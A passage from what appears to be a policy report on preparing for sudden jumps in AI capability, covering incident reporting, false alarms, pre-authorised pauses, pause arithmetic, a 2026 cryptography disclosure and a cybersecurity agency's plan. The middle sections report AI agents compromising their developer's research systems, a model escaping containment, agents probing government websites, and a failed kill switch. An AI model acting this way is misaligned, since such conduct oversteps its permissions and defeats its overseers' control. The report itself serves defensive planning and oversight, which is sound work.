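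SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A capability jump could appear in these summaries, but only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk, and possibly three months late. The law protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, though mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

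The EU code comes closest to requiring a forecast. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. They also agree to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The EU's AI Act requires notice within two weeks of a model meeting a training compute threshold. That threshold could miss a jump that comes from better methods without more compute, and the report could arrive months after a company starts using the model internally.

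The US framework is the least transparent of the four. It comes from a June 2026 executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details. Because access is tied to a planned release, the framework gives no warning of a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

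Mandatory reporting therefore mostly doesn't cover a capability jump without an incident. Chan and colleagues similarly find that mandatory reporting in general either doesn't adequately cover internal AI research or doesn't specify which indicators to report. They want companies to give governments and outside auditors figures including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress. A short deadline would help, such as 72 hours from the first internal estimate that progress may have doubled. It should apply even if the company has not yet confirmed the doubling.

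### Whether false alarms wear out trust

The idea that people stop listening after repeated false alarms is partly true. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher in parts of the United States where the share of false tornado warnings was one standard deviation higher. People there may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that they took warnings less seriously.

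Evidence from hurricane evacuations is more reassuring. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes threatened the Carolinas in 1996. Evacuating for the first storm had proved unnecessary for many of them, but this had little influence on whether they left for the second. However, two storms in one summer can't show how people would respond after ten false alarms.

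*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes gave false alarms. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

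AI alarms would go to a few hundred officials and managers instead of the public, and nobody has tested how such a group reacts to repeated false alarms. They should at least know in advance that the detector described above gives an alarm about once every 15 months, and that there is a 39% chance its first three alarms are all false. Otherwise, they may conclude after the third that the system is broken. A false alarm is also less embarrassing if it came with a probability and a response scaled to it, because nobody will have claimed certainty or shut down a data centre.

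### Keeping a record of alarms

Whoever runs the system should log every reading, including those that don't lead to an alarm, because it is impossible to calculate a false-alarm rate without the quiet periods. Each entry should contain:

- the date of the underlying data and the date the result became available
- the indicator, the exact wording of the threshold and the estimate with its uncertainty
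- the probability of a jump and the alarm level
- who decided, who disagreed and what response followed
- the evidence that would confirm the alarm or end it, with a date for the next review

Nobody should edit an entry once it has been recorded. Later information should go in a new entry, so that a hindcast can use what people knew at the time.

The Brier score is a better way to score probabilities than counting hits and false alarms, because a forecaster who says 30% is not wrong if nothing happens. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If three of ten alarms turn out to be true, a forecaster who gave each a probability of 30% would score 0.21, and one who gave each 90% would score 0.57.

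Jumps are so rare that scoring a warning system on them alone would take many years. Forecasters should also answer smaller questions every month, such as whether the next major model will score above the trend or whether a second test will confirm the first one's result. Their scores should beat those of a simple trend line. A separate tally should record how much time each true alarm left to act, so that alarms that came too late don't count as successes.

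## Planning for a short warning

Planners who face a negative margin can respond faster, slow the jump, or do more of the work before any alarm. In the example at the start of this report, faster confirmation and decisions eliminated most of a three-month shortfall, and doing work before the alarm eliminated the rest.

### Responding faster

Pre-authorising an action saves time in an emergency because people have already argued about it. They have to write down the signal that triggers the action, what the action is, who carries it out and when the authorisation lapses.

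OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own research. Software monitors models' internal activity while they train or take tests with tools, and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that something is wrong.

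OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Raising and checking an alert can take an hour, so stopping output faster would save almost no time. Monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was halting some of the work on its Astra model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It could act quickly partly because its risk framework, first written in 2023, already covered the case.

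At the highest risk level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. This is weaker than the commitment to pause development that Fortune (2026) describes. The company's leaders can also reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group. The framework therefore does not fully pre-authorise action, because somebody still has to decide whether to act.

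Governments need plans that name the people in charge. Chan and colleagues want them to keep emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including ones that cause mass job losses, international instability or a loss of control over AI. These emergencies would involve different officials, since a labour ministry can't disconnect a data centre, for example. With only one general plan, officials might spend the first days of an emergency working out who is responsible.

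### What exercises have found

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' review of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over four years. In this role-playing game about the future of AI, players act as governments and AI companies. Races between players were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was important in many games, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of AI development.

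These findings are the organisers' own impressions of a game they run, and its rules contain their assumptions about AI. They are better evidence of how people negotiate under pressure than of what AI will do. Still, a government counting on an agreement during a crisis should take the result seriously and work out beforehand how each side would check that the other was complying.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises in 2024 on security incidents involving AI. In January 2025, it published a playbook, based on lessons from the exercises, on what information companies and the agency should share about such an incident. Sharing is voluntary, so the playbook helps most with companies that already want to cooperate.

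Discussion exercises can't show whether equipment works. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026. A drill in which staff halt a real training run might have found the fault earlier. It would take up some training time, but much less than an uncontrolled incident would.

### Slowing the jump

Only the companies that build AI can slow a jump directly. OpenAI did so several times in 2026. According to Fortune, the pause it announced in August was the first time it had paused any part of its AI development for safety reasons.

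| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents have compromised its research systems. It shuts down a service used for training, then restores it with restrictions. |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, and restricts work on the model. |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remains on hold. |
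| 1 September | It confirms that Astra has reached the critical level, and limits the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models. |
| 28 September | It delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| 1 October | The September pause ends. |

The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning, whereas the restrictions of 7 August largely shifted chips from Astra models to other models. In the following week, the allocation to Astra models fell by 59.2%, while that to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reported in September that the increase made up for about 85% of the decline.

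The company didn't publish the shares behind these percentages, but they can be worked out. If Astra's share before the restrictions was a and everything else was 100 − a, then:

0.172 × (100 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives a share of about 25% for Astra.

| | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The numbers don't add up exactly because of rounding. Total use fell by only about 2% because researchers found other uses for the chips, so the restrictions slowed work on Astra without slowing OpenAI's reinforcement learning as a whole. A company that wants to slow its overall progress would have to limit its total computing power, or a shared service that every project needs, as OpenAI did in July.

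These figures cover one week and one type of training, and they don't measure how much the other projects added to AI capabilities. Some of the work that stopped was probably safety work, since most of the computing power for Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment projects when moving work to its more secure systems, but many projects were still on hold in mid-August.

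The delay gave the company time to make Astra safer to release. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. It was also telling software maintainers about two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found during testing. Astra had launched by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned its release, so the public had about five weeks' notice at most.

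Five weeks of extra safeguards did not prevent the incident of 20 September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resulting pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. So outsiders learned of the 11-day pause when it was almost half over. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

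OpenAI's more recent *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Without adequate evidence of safety, the run would stop by default, even if nobody had raised an alarm. This would help with jumps that give no warning, provided that someone outside the training team judges the evidence.

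### What a pause at one company cannot do

Suppose the leading company pauses for P months, and its closest rival is d months behind and keeps going. The date on which somebody first builds the dangerous capability moves back by:

delay = min(P, d)

If the leading company pauses for six months and its rival is two months behind, the world gains two months before the rival catches up. During the other four, the leader falls behind and the world gains no more time. A pause by a company that isn't leading gains the world no time.

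OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if every rival had paused too, that would have covered less than a third of the three-month shortfall in the example, and not all of them did. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That may have been a reasonable judgement about Anthropic's own models, but it meant that OpenAI's pause could gain the world no more time than OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. Any such lead was probably short, since the top position on Epoch AI's index changed hands that autumn.

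Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the frontier companies have signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, calls for international coordination. A joint pause would make d irrelevant for the companies that took part, but each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

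A pause also can't remove a capability that already exists elsewhere. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking capability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. Defenders should use a pause to fix vulnerable systems, because attackers will probably get the same capability from another developer.

### The cryptography case of December 2026

In late 2026, AI threatened some of the encryption that protects the internet. This time most of the slow preparation was already done, because governments had been getting ready for a different danger.

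| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invites proposals for cryptography that would withstand quantum computers |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes its first three standards |
| 28 July 2026 | Anthropic publishes an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a candidate for a further standard, and HAWK's designers withdraw it the next day |
| Before the public announcement | Anthropic and OpenAI tell the US government about weaknesses in cryptography already in use |
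| 2 December 2026 | The US National Security Agency urges the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards |
| 5 December 2026 | The two companies announce the discovery |
| First half of 2027 | Both companies plan to have switched their own systems |

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says that each company found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the new standards are unaffected.

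Outsiders could not check the companies' account, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

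Telling governments first gave the most sensitive networks a head start of at least three days over the public. This was possible because officials could recommend a tested replacement without describing the flaw, so the warning gave attackers relatively little help.

Without the standards, NIST would have had to start looking for replacements. The original process took seven years and eight months, so if NIST had begun again on 5 December 2026 and worked twice as fast, it would have finished in October 2030. Until then, agencies could have recommended longer keys, though these might not have helped against an unknown mathematical weakness. They could also have taken their most sensitive systems offline, but banks and hospitals can't stay offline for four years.

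Rushing the process would have been risky, too. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an Anthropic model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. A standard NIST adopted in a hurry might have failed in the same way. But AI could now help find such flaws before a standard is adopted, so a new process might not need eight years.

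A standard protects nobody until people install it. Before the discovery, the US and UK were planning to complete the switch by 2035. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later if they learn to break the encryption, and switching later won't protect those messages. Some systems have no owner who can order a change. Bitcoin, for example, depends on agreement among its users, and its price fell sharply after the news.

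The same solution worked against both threats partly by luck, since NIST had prepared for quantum computers, not for AI that is good at mathematics. Planners can improve their chances by choosing measures that protect against several causes of the same harm. They can also keep a backup, as NIST did in March 2025 when it selected an algorithm based on different mathematics in case someone finds a weakness in its main encryption standard.

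### Which preparations pay off without a jump

Replacing old cryptography would have been worthwhile even if AI had never threatened it. Other preparations are useful only if a jump comes. The cost-loss rule for alarm levels can take account of this difference. If a measure costs C, brings benefits worth B even without a jump, and avoids a further loss L if a jump comes, it is worthwhile when:

p > (C − B) ÷ L

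Suppose a government can spend $100 million on updating old hospital software, which would prevent $2 billion of damage if AI capability jumped. If the work has no other benefit, the chance of a jump must be above 5% for the work to be worth its cost. If the work also prevents $80 million of damage from ordinary hackers, the chance only has to be above 1%. If it prevents more than $100 million of that damage, the government should do the work whatever the chance of a jump.

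Chan and colleagues propose many measures of both kinds, ranging from better medical countermeasures to options for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres. They would also require companies to test some automated research systems on isolated networks, so that a model that tried to escape could not reach the outside world.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They think advanced AI could later help solve many of the resulting problems, so they recommend early work on those that will arrive before such help or become much harder to solve if people wait. One example is a small group using AI to seize power, because that group could then block any attempt to reverse this. They also recommend early work on rules for resources in space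 and for the treatment of digital minds.

| Measure | Proposed by | Benefit without a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Better medical countermeasures | Chan and colleagues | High, because they also help against natural epidemics |
| AI tools for government staff | Chan and colleagues; MacAskill and Moorhouse | High if the tools are reliable |
| Emergency plans and war games | Chan and colleagues | Moderate, because other crises need some of the same people and procedures |
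| Isolated test networks | Chan and colleagues | Moderate, because current models already escape from tests |
| Reports on automated AI research | Chan and colleagues | Moderate, because they can also show that progress is normal |
| Power to pause research workloads | Chan and colleagues | Low |
| Ways to verify an agreement to slow down | Chan and colleagues | Low |
| Rules for space and digital minds | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Low for now |

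The measures near the top should be easiest to fund, because people who disagree about AI can still support them. But a measure can be worth keeping even if it would do little good without a jump. Verification, for example, is a kind of insurance. A joint pause would probably fail without it, and it would take years to develop. Governments can begin with the cheap parts, such as research and draft agreements.

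A RAND report takes a different approach and ties each kind of policy to its own evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide policies as follows:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Safety and security measures | When capabilities change the balance between attackers and defenders, or weaken existing safeguards |
| Investment in innovation | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
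| Help for workers | When the labour market shows effects such as job losses |

Planning for a short warning keeps a government from waiting to act until people agree on when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning to military planning, in which officials prepare for a plausible and serious event without first agreeing on its probability. They also accept that much of the preparation would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

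Their two triggers for revising longer forecasts need some care. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks. METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't currently confirm whether this trigger has been met. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for work completed with only high-level supervision rose by 25 percentage points in the five months to August 2026, and at that rate it would pass 50% in January 2027. That figure measures something slightly different and covers only one company, but it suggests that a government that reviews its triggers once a year could find that one had been met many months earlier.

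Labour-market evidence also arrives late by design. The delay is acceptable for retraining programmes in a gradual transition, but in a fast one people could lose their jobs before the programmes exist. A government could write the rules for emergency support in advance and wait for the evidence before paying anyone.

### Objections to acting early

Early action can waste money on a danger that never arrives, and the precautions themselves can do harm. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra's cyber features would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems. Blocking that work does the most harm when defenders have a temporary advantage over attackers, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". It would be better to give trusted defenders supervised access and keep the features from everyone else.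 Someone has to vet those defenders in advance, or the window will pass while they are being checked.

Emergency powers could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every AI company except one it favours. A minister could also exaggerate an alarm to gain control over a company or silence a critic. The usual protections would help: the power lapses after a few days, the government publishes its reason for using it, and a court or legislature reviews its use. The power should apply to a type of activity, such as training runs above a certain size, and not to companies that officials pick during the crisis. These protections can't stop a government that ignores its own laws, so the power should be no broader than the response requires.

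Automatic responses can misfire. Astra's safeguards, for example, may stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The detector from the start of this report would set off about three false responses in five years. If a second, fully independent detector of the same quality had to confirm each alarm, false responses would fall to about one every 34 years, though the pair would miss more jumps. Planners can therefore let one alarm trigger small, reversible actions and require two for major ones.

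The hardest objection is that competitors may not stop, which is a strong reason not to rely on a pause at one company. The objection is weak against most preparation, because new cryptography and repaired software protect people no matter who builds the dangerous model. Competition also gives companies a reason to make conditional commitments, in which each agrees to pause if the others do and an inspector confirms it. These commitments would not bind a company or country that refuses to sign, so they can add to defensive work but not replace it.

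### A plan for a national cybersecurity agency

Suppose a national cybersecurity agency is responsible for 2,000 important systems in hospitals, power companies, banks and government offices. It fears a model that can break into well-protected networks without human help. Its engineers can help operators secure 200 systems a month, so the whole job takes ten months. These invented numbers let us compare a year of warning with a month or a day.

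| | A year | A month | A day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signal | Models complete most stages of a simulated attack | A company reports the capability in an unreleased model | Such a model leaks, or attacks have begun |
| Who decides | The minister, because the work needs a larger budget | The head of the agency | The duty officer, under orders approved in advance |
| Systems the agency can secure | All 2,000 | 200 | 6 or 7 |
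| Main response | Secure everything | Secure the most important systems | Disconnect the most exposed systems |

Before any of these signals appear, the agency should rank the 2,000 systems by how much harm an attack on each would cause. If it protected 200 at random after a month's warning, it would prevent about a tenth of the harm. If the top 200 systems on the list accounted for half of all the possible harm, protecting those instead would prevent half. The list would be cheap to make and would also help the agency defend against ordinary criminals.

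The agency should also arrange access to restricted AI models before it needs them. Astra's strongest cyber features went only to a small group of testers, and an agency that applies during a crisis may not get access. A basic level of protection should not depend on a forecast, so the agency could require all operators to keep offline backups and be able to run essential services by hand for three days.

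If it has a year of warning, the agency can secure all the systems with two months to spare. It should start with the highest-ranked ones in case the danger comes early, and begin replacing vulnerable cryptography at the same time, although some equipment will take more than a year to change. The minister should review the evidence every three months. If models stop improving at the simulated attack, the agency can return to its normal pace without having wasted the work.

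The public had roughly a month's notice of Astra. In the first two days, the agency should ask an outside evaluator to confirm the company's report and request supervised access to the model. It can then use the model to search the 200 most important systems for flaws and help operators fix them. It should also ask the company to delay the wider release, but plan as if the company will refuse. Operators outside the top 200 should get a short list of steps they can take without the agency's engineers, such as removing unused remote access. After 30 days, the agency should compare the evidence with the conditions it wrote down for ending the alarm.

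A day is too short for repairs, so the plan consists mainly of disconnecting systems and preventing attacks from spreading.

| Time after the report | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Call the company and an outside evaluator to check the report | Duty officer |
| Second hour | Issue the prepared orders unless the report has proved false | Duty officer |
| By hour 6 | Cut remote access to the 50 most exposed systems and switch to manual operation | Operators |
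| By hour 12 | Check that backups are offline and publish what is known and unknown | Operators and press office |
| By hour 24 | Begin repairs on the highest-ranked systems | Engineers |
| Hour 72 | Orders lapse unless the head of the agency renews them | Head of the agency |

The duty officer acts unless someone shows the report to be false, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The officer will therefore sometimes disconnect 50 systems unnecessarily. The agency should choose systems whose operators can tolerate three days of manual work, and exclude any whose disconnection could endanger patients or cut off power. It needs to protect those in another way, such as by having extra staff watch the network.

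Some operators may not receive the order to disconnect, especially if attackers have already disrupted communications. Operators should have permission to disconnect without waiting for it when they see agreed signs of an attack, just as people on a tsunami coast leave when the ground shakes.

The agency should rehearse the one-day plan twice a year, at least once without warning the duty officer. In each drill, operators should actually disconnect a few systems and run them by hand. If they take ten hours instead of six, the agency can shorten the list of 50, give operators more training, or change the plan to allow ten hours.
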